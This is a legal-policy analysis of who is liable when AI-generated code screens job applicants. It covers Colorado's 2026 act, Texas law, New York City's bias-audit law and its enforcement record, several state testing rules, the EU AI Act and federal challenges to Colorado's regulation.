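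According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary page for *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the bill on 1 May 2026, the House passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1 on 12 May. Governor Polis signed it two days later. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care. It instead requires developers to give deployers documentation, such as a list of known risks, and requires deployers to notify the people they judge. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, enough for an estimated 0.4 of a full-time job. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

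A separate section on liability, 6-1-1707, applies when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. It requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to each one's share, which is roughly the third view. Whether courts can assign any of that fault to a model developer depends on the definitions.

### The generated function as regulated technology

The act regulates technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, which someone uses to make or assist a decision about an individual. The technology is "covered" when it materially influences a consequential decision, including one about a job. The recruiting office's function uses applicants' details to rank all 400 of them, and the company interviews only the top 20. The function is therefore a covered technology, even though nobody sold it and it may be thirty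 lines long.

The model that wrote the function is a separate technology and is probably not covered. If the employee typed in only the column headings, the model processed no applicant's data, and the program it wrote contained nothing about any individual. If the employee uploaded the whole spreadsheet, the applicants would have a better argument that the model is covered. Even then, the company bases its decision on the function's ranking.

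The format of the code may matter too. The act exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning or large language models. If the model writes the same rule as a spreadsheet formula, the company could claim the exemption because the formula runs without any model. That claim should probably fail, because a formula that sorts 400 people and puts 20 at the top leaves little for a human to analyze.

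The company is a deployer because it uses the function on applicants. It is not a developer under the act, which excludes anyone who builds a system for internal purposes and does not supply it to others. The model developer doesn't easily fit the definition either. The act defines a developer as someone who develops or supplies a covered technology, makes a component meant for one, or modifies an existing system so that it becomes covered. The model is not a component of the function, because the function runs without it.

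Applicants could argue that the model developer developed the function, because its service wrote every line. This is their best argument, and it is supported by a comparison with a freelance programmer. A freelancer in Colorado who has a model write the function and delivers it to a client is a "developer", because the internal-use exclusion no longer applies. It seems odd to hold the freelancer responsible for pasting code but exempt the company whose service wrote it. Still, the definition lists developing alongside offering, selling, leasing and licensing, which suggests that "developer" means a company that brings a decision tool to market.

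| Arrangement | Covered technology | Likely "developer" under the act | Model developer's share of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs generated code itself (variants A, B and C) | The function | Nobody | Probably none |
| A freelancer has a model write the function and delivers it to the company | The function | The freelancer | Probably none |
| Generated code sends each résumé to a hosted model for a score | The function together with the model | The model developer, if it meant the model for such systems and knew of this one | Possible if screening was an intended or advertised use |
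| An AI agent ranks applicants and rejects them (variant D) | The AI agent | Arguably the model developer | Possible if screening was an intended or advertised use |

The act divides fault among the companies that supply and use decision systems, regardless of who chose the criterion. It therefore treats variants A, B and C the same, although the employee chose the criterion in A and the model chose it in B and C. The act assigns the model developer no share of the fault even in variant B, where the argument for assigning it one is strongest.

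The act also requires a vendor to tell its customers about known risks and the kinds of data it used for training. When nobody counts as the developer, nobody has to warn the company that models tend to include sex and age. The company must still notify applicants before it uses the function, explain within 30 days of a rejection what part the function played, and offer a human review on request where that is commercially reasonable. To do that well, somebody at the company has to understand the code.

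The attorney general is to clarify how much human involvement takes a function outside the act. Labor and Employment Law Insights describes two alternatives in the draft rules of August 2026. Under the first, the act covers the ranking unless its effect was trivial. Under the second, the act covers the ranking only if it was a substantial factor, and a company could argue that it was not by pointing to recruiters who studied the applications themselves and had the authority to disagree. A company that never opens the other 380 applications would probably be covered under both.

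The draft also covers a vendor that builds one covered technology into another and passes the product on. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) explains that documentation should flow between such companies. However, if the underlying model is not a covered technology, there may be no documentation to pass along.

### Dividing the damages

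Suppose a vendor's tool discriminates, the applicants prove $200,000 in damages, and the court finds the vendor 40 per cent at fault and the employer 60 per cent. The vendor owes $80,000 and the employer $120,000. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicants may collect only the vendor's $80,000. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full $200,000 from the vendor. Section 6-1-1707 does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows. Existing law may allow little, because Colorado has limited most tort defendants to their own share of damages since the 1980s.

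Dividing fault is fair to each defendant, but applicants bear the risk that one defendant cannot pay. They also have to persuade a court to assess each company's contribution, which is difficult when the companies know far more than the applicants do. A model developer with a small percentage of the fault might not be worth suing, because the applicants would face a large legal team to recover a small part of their loss.

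It is unclear whether the section makes any new company liable. It says a developer "may be held liable" in a suit under state discrimination law, which could make every developer a possible defendant. But other parts of the act state that it creates no new private right to sue, and the official summary presents the section as a way to allocate fault in suits under existing law. On that reading, an applicant first needs a claim against the developer under existing law. Colorado's employment discrimination law forbids anyone, employer or not, to aid or abet discrimination, but a model developer that did not know about the applicants would have a good defense. The act leaves product-liability law and other existing remedies alone, so the uncertain tort theories also remain available.

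Contracts cannot easily undo the court's division of fault. Vendors often promise to cover a customer's legal costs, or require the customer to cover theirs. Section 6-1-1707 voids such clauses between a developer and a deployer when they would cover a company's own part in unlawful discrimination. An employer that carelessly runs a biased tool can no longer make the vendor pay for that carelessness, nor can a vendor make its customers pay for its design faults, though both may still buy insurance.

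As an exception, a developer that has met its documentation duties can enforce a clause that makes the customer pay if the customer used the technology in a way the developer did not intend or advertise. A model developer could forbid screening in its terms, have customers promise to cover any resulting claims, and keep both protections. Since the developer would owe no damages under this section for an unintended use, the clause would matter more for legal fees and claims under other laws.

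### What a use policy is worth

Under the act, a developer is liable only for uses that it "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". A policy that forbids using the model for hiring decisions is good evidence that hiring was not an intended use. But the list is joined by "or", so the applicants should need to prove only one item. If the developer's policy bans résumé screening but its promotional video shows an AI agent screening résumés, the video ought to be enough to prove that the developer marketed or advertised that use, despite the policy.

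In variant D, much would depend on how broadly a court reads such a list. A developer that sells an AI agent for "office work" has not mentioned hiring, but sorting job applications is office work, so the employee used the agent for the kind of task it was sold to do. An express ban on this use would probably protect the developer in such a close case. Without a ban, the applicants could reasonably argue that advertising help with everything includes advertising help with sorting job applications.

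The act's definitions also exempt tools that communicate with people in natural language to give information, answer questions or generate other content. The exemption applies only if no one has marketed or intended the tool for consequential decisions and a use policy forbids using its content in such decisions. The 2024 act had a similar exemption but required a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. The new policy requirement concerns where people use the output, so a developer can meet it without making the output any fairer.

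A coding assistant that works through a chat window fits much of this description, since code is content and the act counts employees among the "consumers" whom an exempt tool may address. However, the section on liability refers to what the *developer* intended, while the exemption fails if *a person* intended the tool for a consequential decision. A recruiter who asks for a function to rank job applicants has that intention. The developer would answer, reasonably, that the recruiter meant to use the function in the decision and the chat tool only to write the function. But that answer concedes that the function is a separate technology, which the exemption does not protect.

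The case for exempting an AI agent that runs the code and emails the rejections is weaker. The agent exchanges messages with the employee, but its purpose in variant D is to process applications. Counting that as answering questions would require a very broad reading of the exemption.

The remaining exemption says that a company that designed a component for decision systems is not a "developer" if someone built the component into a covered technology without the company's "actual knowledge". This doesn't help a model developer with ordinary generated code, which contains no part of the model. It matters when the code sends each résumé to a hosted model for a score, because the model is then a working part of the system. The developer's logs may hold thousands of requests to rate a job applicant from one to ten. It is unclear whether a company actually knows what is in logs that no employee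 has read. Elsewhere the act uses the broader phrase "knows or reasonably should know", so the choice of "actual" looks deliberate.

### Whether the exemptions reward ignorance

Together, these provisions give a model developer reason to write a broad prohibition and then avoid checking whether users follow it. A developer may lose the component exemption if it studies its logs and finds employers building screening systems, but keeps it if it never checks. Ramakrishnan raises the more general problem that the threat of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders cannot easily discover. He concludes that lawsuits are no substitute for regulation in which the government or neutral experts check that developers investigate and disclose these risks.

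A developer also gives up little by banning the use of generated content in hiring if it never enforces the ban. An employee rushing to sort a spreadsheet is unlikely to have read the ban. Job applicants have not agreed to it, yet it can reduce the damages they recover.

Opponents of this view reply that a general tool has more uses than its maker can foresee. The same model can rank job applicants or football teams, and a function that uses a person's sex may be part of a medical study or an audit for discrimination. If the developer were liable for all these uses, it would have to supervise millions of customers whose purposes it cannot see. The employer knows that it is hiring and can read the code. A careful employer can at least learn from a clear prohibition that the developer has not tested the model for hiring.

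This reply is persuasive for unusual uses but much less so for hiring, where several research groups have already published tests of generated code. Without knowing which companies are recruiting, a developer can know that some of its users are, and can measure how often its model adds sex as a criterion when asked for "a good ranking". A rule could require developers to take reasonable care over uses they could have foreseen and excuse them for the rest, which was roughly the approach of the repealed 2024 act.

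The attorney general's rules can clarify the definitions but cannot restore the duty of care. Both sides have pressed for changes anyway. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules at the October 2026 hearing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw complains that this promise would not bind the department.

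### Texas asks only about intent

Texas has a much narrower rule. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

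In variant A, the request is evidence of the employee's intent, and perhaps the company's. The model developer had no such intent, and the act does not hold it liable for another person's prohibited use of its system. In variants B and C, nobody intended the result, so the act does not apply to anyone. A Texas employer can still be liable for disparate impact under the state's older employment law, and it would then be the only party liable for a criterion that the model proposed.

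Texas law is better than Colorado's in one respect, because it gives model developers less reason to avoid looking for discrimination. A company in Texas has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, so a developer there risks little by checking whether its model writes discriminatory code. In Colorado, the same developer could lose an exemption by finding out what its customers have built.

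## The view that audits and records should do the work

Whichever company is legally liable, a lawsuit begins only when someone suspects discrimination, and rejected applicants rarely know what code screened them out. Supporters of audits therefore want employers to test the code before using it and to keep records of what it does.

*An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021) describes a 53-year-old man applying for a job that requires a degree. The online form's menu of graduation years goes back only to 2000, so he can't complete the application and gives up. The company never formally rejects him, and its system may have no record that he tried to apply.

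Applicants who do sue often lack evidence. Warren Gladden, a Black applicant, sued NASA because its résumé software had not advanced him. NASA testified that the software ignored race, gender and age, though it could still have used a proxy for one of them. The court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Alireza Vazirabadi sued Denver Health after stating on its online form that he was over forty and spoke Farsi. He lost because the court found that his allegations rested "solely on conjecture". These cases don't show that the software discriminated, but neither man could find out whether it had, because the employer has the figures and software makers can invoke trade secrets to keep their methods private.

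Pauline Kim, another law professor, had argued that the law permits employers to audit hiring software for discrimination and correct what they find. Ajunwa goes further and argues that the law requires audits. Building on David Oppenheimer's comparison of employment discrimination with negligence, she argues that if employers owe applicants a duty to avoid practices that restrict equal opportunity, an employer that screens by algorithm cannot meet that duty without regular audits. Audits need data, so she would also require employers to keep it. She favors independent auditors who promise to protect trade secrets.

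Courts have not adopted a general duty to audit. Disparate-impact law already gives employers a reason to test in principle, but the threat of liability is weak when nobody is likely to discover a proxy. New York City's council required the audits by statute.

### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

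DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets two tests for whether a tool counts. The first requires that the employer use the tool's output as the only factor, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions that people reached on other grounds. The recruiting office's function meets this test because the office interviews the top 20 applicants in the function's ranking and looks at nothing else.

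Under the second test, the tool must produce a prediction or a classification, and a computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs and their relative importance in order to improve accuracy. An if-then rule that a recruiter wrote by hand fails this test because the recruiter chose the inputs.

A general-purpose model complicates this, because when it writes the rule, a computer has chosen both the inputs and the points each one earns. Applicants could add that the statute covers any computational process "derived from" artificial intelligence, which describes a generated function fairly well. The company would answer that the model did not improve accuracy, because it wrote a plausible rule without checking it against any data, and that the finished function contains no AI. DCWP's rule does not mention generated code. The company's reading fits the words about accuracy better, though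 the applicants' reading fits the law's purpose. An employer deciding for itself whether to pay for an audit will probably prefer the company's reading.

Code that trains a predictor is more likely to fall under the law, but the rule's wording leaves a gap there too. The rule requires the computer to identify both the inputs and their importance. If an employee lists the inputs by hand and the program calculates only the weights, the company can argue that the law doesn't cover the tool. If a general-purpose model chose the inputs, as in the tests by Bui and colleagues, then computers identified both the inputs and their importance.

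Coverage would not help every applicant. The audit has to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but it does not have to consider age. The function in variant A, which marks down anyone over 50, could pass without the auditor looking at its age rule.

### Auditing a function that has no vendor

When an employer buys a tool, the vendor often arranges the audit and lets customers post the results, though it has no duty to do so. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies are responsible for ensuring that an audit took place. A company whose employee had a model write the function must therefore commission the audit itself.

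The audit calculation is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, but the auditor must be a person or group with no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, no job with the employer or vendor, and no financial interest in either. That rules out the employee who asked for the code, everyone else on the company's payroll, and the model itself.

Data is a bigger problem. An audit must normally use historical data, meaning results from the tool's actual use on applicants. A function that a model has just written has no historical data, and no other employer uses it, so the company has no one else's data to use either. It has to rely on what DCWP calls test data. The best available test data would come from running last year's applicants through the new function, if the company recorded their sex and race. DCWP does not allow anyone to guess those traits from names or photographs. But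 it sets no standard for test data beyond requiring an explanation of where the data came from. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits that used random numbers from Python as the applicants' scores, so their results revealed nothing about the tool.

The company must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection or scoring rate, and impact ratio for each group. It must also say how many applicants the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown. The company must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice of its use of such a tool and of the characteristics the tool assesses.

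The local law lets a company keep using a tool whatever the audit finds, although ordinary discrimination law might not. This would apply even to a result like the one in DCWP's own example of a scoring audit, where a tool that rates "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

### Selections and scores

If a tool selects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates, as in the earlier example of 40 men and 24 women advancing. If it only scores them, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of that group scoring above the median. The impact ratio is each group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

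Suppose a function scores six men and six women.

| Group | Scores | Above the median of 62 | Scoring rate | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 95, 92, 90, 45, 40, 30 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Women | 78, 76, 74, 50, 44, 38 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0 |

The sixth and seventh highest scores are 74 and 50, so the median is 62. Half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.00, a perfect result. But if the company interviews only the top three scorers, who are all men, the women's impact ratio based on selections is 0.

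A company that interviews 20 people out of 400 cares about the top 5 per cent, and the median gives little information about them. Whether the formula for selection or the one for scoring applies may depend on one line of code. A function that returns a list of 20 names selects candidates, but one that returns 400 scores, from which the recruiter takes the first 20, arguably only scores them.

The scoring formula can also fail to produce a result when a rule is simple. For example, a function might give everyone 100 points and deduct ten for a year out of work, penalizing 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Since 160 of the 200 applicants have the full score, the median is 100 and nobody is above it. Both scoring rates are zero, so the impact ratio is zero divided by zero. The audit would have no ratio to report, even though the function penalizes three times as many women as men.

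### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

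These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. A company without an audit may use no such tool, or it may have decided that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Two companies using identical software could reach opposite conclusions about whether the law covers them. Because outsiders cannot check, Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied but not those that didn't, a result they call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

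Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the federal rule of thumb. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They had reason to, because a posted ratio of 0.6 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, whereas the fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Employers with bad results may therefore be the least likely to post them, in which case the published results would make the tools look fairer than they are.

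Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set, 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024, and found that 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. The contrast with Wright and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because a full audit reports 23 ratios (for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations) and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 per cent. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

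Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. If *s* women advance out of *n* who stated their sex, and another *x* applicants did not state theirs, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.90, and 50 more applicants did not say whether they were men or women. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate is 36/150 = 0.24 and the ratio is 0.60. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio is 1.43. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test this way might be below 0.8. Nobody expects all the missing applicants to belong to one group, and under a milder assumption the figure was 28 per cent.

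### The Comptroller's audit and a new commissioner

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

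DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The city therefore missed potential violations even among the companies most likely to have complied.

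DCWP relied almost entirely on complaints, and few came in. A complaint is supposed to include the name and type of the tool, which an applicant cannot know if a recruiter had a model write the code. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has this power and rarely uses it. DCWP cited limited resources and denied that there was evidence of widespread violations. It agreed to adopt 10 of 13 recommendations fully and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It would not set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, still expect more consistent enforcement.

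DCWP has changed since then. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Mamdani has given the agency more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine told an audience in October that the city would regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. DCWP could now look for violations itself, but it has to divide its attention between hiring tools, personalized pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

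### Testing as evidence in California, Illinois and Connecticut

Other states have not copied New York's mandatory audit. California's October 2025 employment regulations leave anti-bias testing voluntary, but a court hearing a discrimination case may consider evidence of testing or the lack of it. This includes how good, recent and broad the testing was, the results, and the employer's response to them.

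This changes the incentive that kept New York employers quiet. An employer that tests, finds a ratio of 0.6 and replaces the function has useful evidence to show a judge. One that finds the same ratio and keeps using the function has weakened its legal position, and one that never tested has to explain why. An employer may still want to keep its results confidential, as Workday did when it successfully claimed attorney-client privilege for its bias testing. But a company generally can't rely on favorable tests in court while using privilege to withhold the others.

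California's regulations are also much broader than New York's. They cover any computational process that makes or helps make an employment decision, including ordinary algorithms and statistics, so the recruiting office's function need not count as AI to be covered. Spreadsheet software is exempt only if it does not make the decision. The four-year record-keeping rule applies to such a system's inputs and outputs and to any data used to customize it for the employer.

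Illinois's HB 3773, which also bans zip codes as proxies, requires no audit and doesn't specify what legal weight testing carries. It forbids employers to use AI in recruitment or hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected class, or if they don't give notice. The act defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, which a fixed rule about employment gaps arguably doesn't do. But the definition expressly includes generative AI, so applicants could argue that the company used AI in hiring when the employee asked a model to write the rule, even if the rule itself is plain code. This argument is untested, but it would make the model's part in variants B and C legally relevant.

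Connecticut's act, signed on 27 May 2026, closely resembles California's approach. BABL AI, an audit firm, notes that both states judge anti-bias testing by the same factors. Testing can count in an employer's favor but doesn't guarantee protection, which ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* calls a "formal safe harbor". It is less clear whether failing to test also counts against an employer. Mondaq's *Connecticut passes legislation regulating the use of AI in employment decisions*, written before the governor signed the act, quotes a clause covering evidence "or lack of evidence" of testing, but the wording Ogletree Deakins quotes after the signing mentions only evidence.

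The act covers systems that process personal data and produce outputs that are a substantial factor in an employment decision, according to a summary on Mondaq. The generated function fits that description even if it learned nothing from data. From October 2027, employers will also have to notify applicants. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* explains that a developer can agree by contract to take over some of an employer's duties if the contract specifies which ones. This is useful to a company that buys a screening product, but a recruiter who accepted a chat service's standard terms has almost certainly not negotiated such a clause.

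### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties that apply before anyone complains. It covers companies outside Europe if people in the EU receive their systems' output. The act treats AI systems intended for recruitment as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

Its main distinction is between a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses one.

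| Party | Typical example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The model developer | Document the model; tell companies that build it into their own systems what it can and cannot do |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A vendor of hiring software | Manage risks, examine the data for bias, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight |
| Deployer | The employer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, inform applicants |

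In Europe, the provider of a hiring system assesses its own compliance, so outside auditors play a smaller role than they do in New York. But the provider must address the risks it finds, while a New York employer only has to publish them. The act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which would help with the data gaps that undermined so many of New York's audits.

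These duties for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law passed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For now, the developer has duties under the act, while the employer using its model to hire has very few.

The developer's duties do not extend to the recruiting office either. The developer must inform companies that integrate its model into their own AI systems, but an employee who asks the model for thirty lines of Python and pastes them into a file has not integrated the model into a system.

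Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, such as by turning a general system into a hiring tool, takes over the provider's duties. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for office work and its terms forbid screening applicants. If an employer uses the agent to rank and reject applicants anyway, as in variant D, the employer probably becomes the provider. Merely using the agent this way probably counts as changing its purpose, because the act defines that purpose by what the original provider intended and advertised, which did not include hiring.

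The original provider normally has to give the new provider information and technical access. It does not have to hand over its documentation if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. As in Colorado, a prohibition in the terms of use therefore protects the developer and leaves the employer with less information. If the developer had instead advertised the agent for recruitment, the developer would be the provider and the employer only a deployer.

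### Whether generated code is an AI system

In variants A to C, the employer runs the function and the model takes no further part, so the first question is whether the function is itself an AI system. If it is, the employer is its provider even without Article 25, because it had the function made and put it to its own use. The employer would then have the full set of duties, from risk management to technical documentation, even though the function took only a minute to write. If the function is ordinary software, the employer has none of these duties.

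Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". If a recruiter writes a rule by hand that deducts points for time out of work, the rule is outside the act because it infers nothing and was defined solely by a person.

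The generated version is harder to classify because no natural person defined the rule in variant C, so the wording of the recital's exclusion does not cover it. But the function still has to infer something to be an AI system, and a line that deducts ten points from anyone with a long gap infers nothing when it runs. The inference happened earlier, when the model wrote the line. The company could add that it adopted the rule as its own when it ran the code. On balance, a plain if-then function is probably ordinary software in Europe, even if a general-purpose AI model wrote all of it.

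This seems a poor result for applicants. A company could avoid the act by having a model write a screening rule rather than screen them directly, though the rule may be just as discriminatory. The distinction still has some merit, because the company can read the rule. European discrimination law also applies to the employer's decision, whatever software it used.

A trained predictor infers, as the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system requires, because it learns from past hires. The European Commission introduced some doubt in its February 2025 guidelines, which mention logistic regression in a passage on optimization methods that fall outside the definition. That passage is about speeding up established calculations, whereas a hiring predictor estimates who deserves an interview. An employer that wants to avoid the provider's duties will probably cite the passage anyway.

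### When the code changes every week

Audits suit software that stays the same. If a company has a model write a new function for each vacancy, it might use fifty in a year, and even a careful audit in January would not cover the function that rejects applicants in June.

Local Law 144 does not solve this problem. If each function is a separate tool, the company needs fifty audits, which no small employer will pay for. If all the functions count as one tool, the company can rely on an audit of code it has since deleted. A milder version of the problem already exists with ordinary vendors' products. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report for 13 tools and employers. The reports lacked version numbers, so the researchers could not tell whether a different ratio reflected a different tool. They recommend that every audit identify the version it tested and that employers keep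 old audits online.

The same unmodified hiring tool can have different effects at different companies. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) points out that one employer may interview everyone who scores above five while another requires a nine. New York lets auditors pool data from several employers. Pooling makes a disparity easier to detect when employers use a tool in the same way, but it can hide the effect of one employer's cutoff.

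A more promising answer is to audit the procedure that produces the code. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An auditor could have the model write 200 functions from the requests a company's recruiters typically make, then run each function on the same past applicants. If 30 of the functions reject women disproportionately, the company knows its procedure is risky, but not whether the function it is using this week does the same.

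For that, it has to test each function before using it. The test can be automatic:

```python
ratio = (women_through / women) / (men_through / men)
if ratio < 0.80:
    hold_for_review(function)
```

This takes a few seconds, costs almost nothing and would detect the gap penalty in variant C. It would run fifty times a year instead of once, though it would not be an independent audit. California and Connecticut already give employers a reason to do it, because a judge assessing how recent the testing was will give little weight to a test of different code.

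The test needs a large enough sample. If 20 of 400 applicants, half of them women, get interviews, a function that chose them at random would still give women a ratio below 0.80 about one time in four. The company would hold up many harmless functions, and its recruiters might learn to ignore the warning. The company might also be tempted to ask the model for new versions until one passes, and that version may have passed by chance rather than because it is fair. Gerchick and colleagues raise a similar concern about auditors who choose the data or model with the best-looking results, known as "discrimination-hacking". Testing the chosen function on a second set of applicants would reduce the risk.

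European law handles changing systems somewhat better. If a provider describes planned changes in its original assessment, those changes do not require a new one. But this provision is for systems that continue to learn after release, and it is doubtful whether a newly written function is still the same system.

Records cost less than audits and remain more useful when things change. If the company saves each function, the request that produced it, the model version and a list of who passed, an applicant's lawyers can rerun the code years later with the penalty removed. Records don't help the people rejected in the meantime unless one of them sues or a regulator asks for them. California's rule comes close to requiring these records, but its definition of the data employers must keep does not expressly mention the program. An employer that saved the applications and scores but overwrote the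 function could show how many women it had turned away, but might be unable to show which line of code was responsible.

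## The view that pressure on developers distorts models

A company that tests its ranking function and finds an impact ratio of 0.6 has good reason to change something. Some AI companies, some conservative lawyers and the Trump administration think the pressure to make that change is the problem. They argue that a developer facing liability for unequal results will alter accurate outputs until the results look more equal, and that adjusting anyone's result because of race or sex is itself discrimination, whichever group gains.

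The accuracy argument is strongest against liability for the model developer. A warehouse accused of disparate impact may be able to show that its packers must lift 20 kilograms, although fewer women than men can. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot do this for every employer that uses its code, because it does not know what their jobs involve. If the developer had to pay for unequal results, its cheapest precaution might be to have the model avoid every factor on which groups differ, including those necessary for the job. Employers would then get worse rankings without knowing why.

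Critics often cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers when users asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range was wrong. The episode is good evidence that developers can distort outputs in pursuit of fairness. Because no law had required the tuning, it is little help in judging whether liability would make them do so.

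### An executive order and a lawsuit

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, in which he wrote that Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might "force AI models to produce false results". He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how federal consumer law applies when developers change outputs to meet a state's requirements, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The order remains in force, but a president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the agencies and the courts.

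xAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that develops the Grok model, sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 to block Senate Bill 24-205, the act that Colorado has since replaced. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company describes AI systems as instruments of free expression that can spread knowledge in ways the printing press never could. It says the act would make it "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote the state's views, on racial justice in particular, in a passage that Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes. Besides this free-speech claim, xAI invoked other parts of the Constitution, HR Dive reported.

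The free-speech claim is stronger for some uses of Grok than for others. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, agrees that the Constitution protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot will say, but it regards a discriminatory decision about a job or a loan as conduct, not speech. It relies on *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from printing job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The columns were printed words, but they helped employers discriminate illegally, as a function that ranks applicants by sex would.

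The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It relied on equal protection, objecting in its announcement (Justice Department, 2026) that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, summarize the department's case as a claim that Colorado both compelled and allowed developers to discriminate. The department overstated the exemption. Colorado's text covered "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool", which fits advertising a job more widely better than choosing whom to hire.

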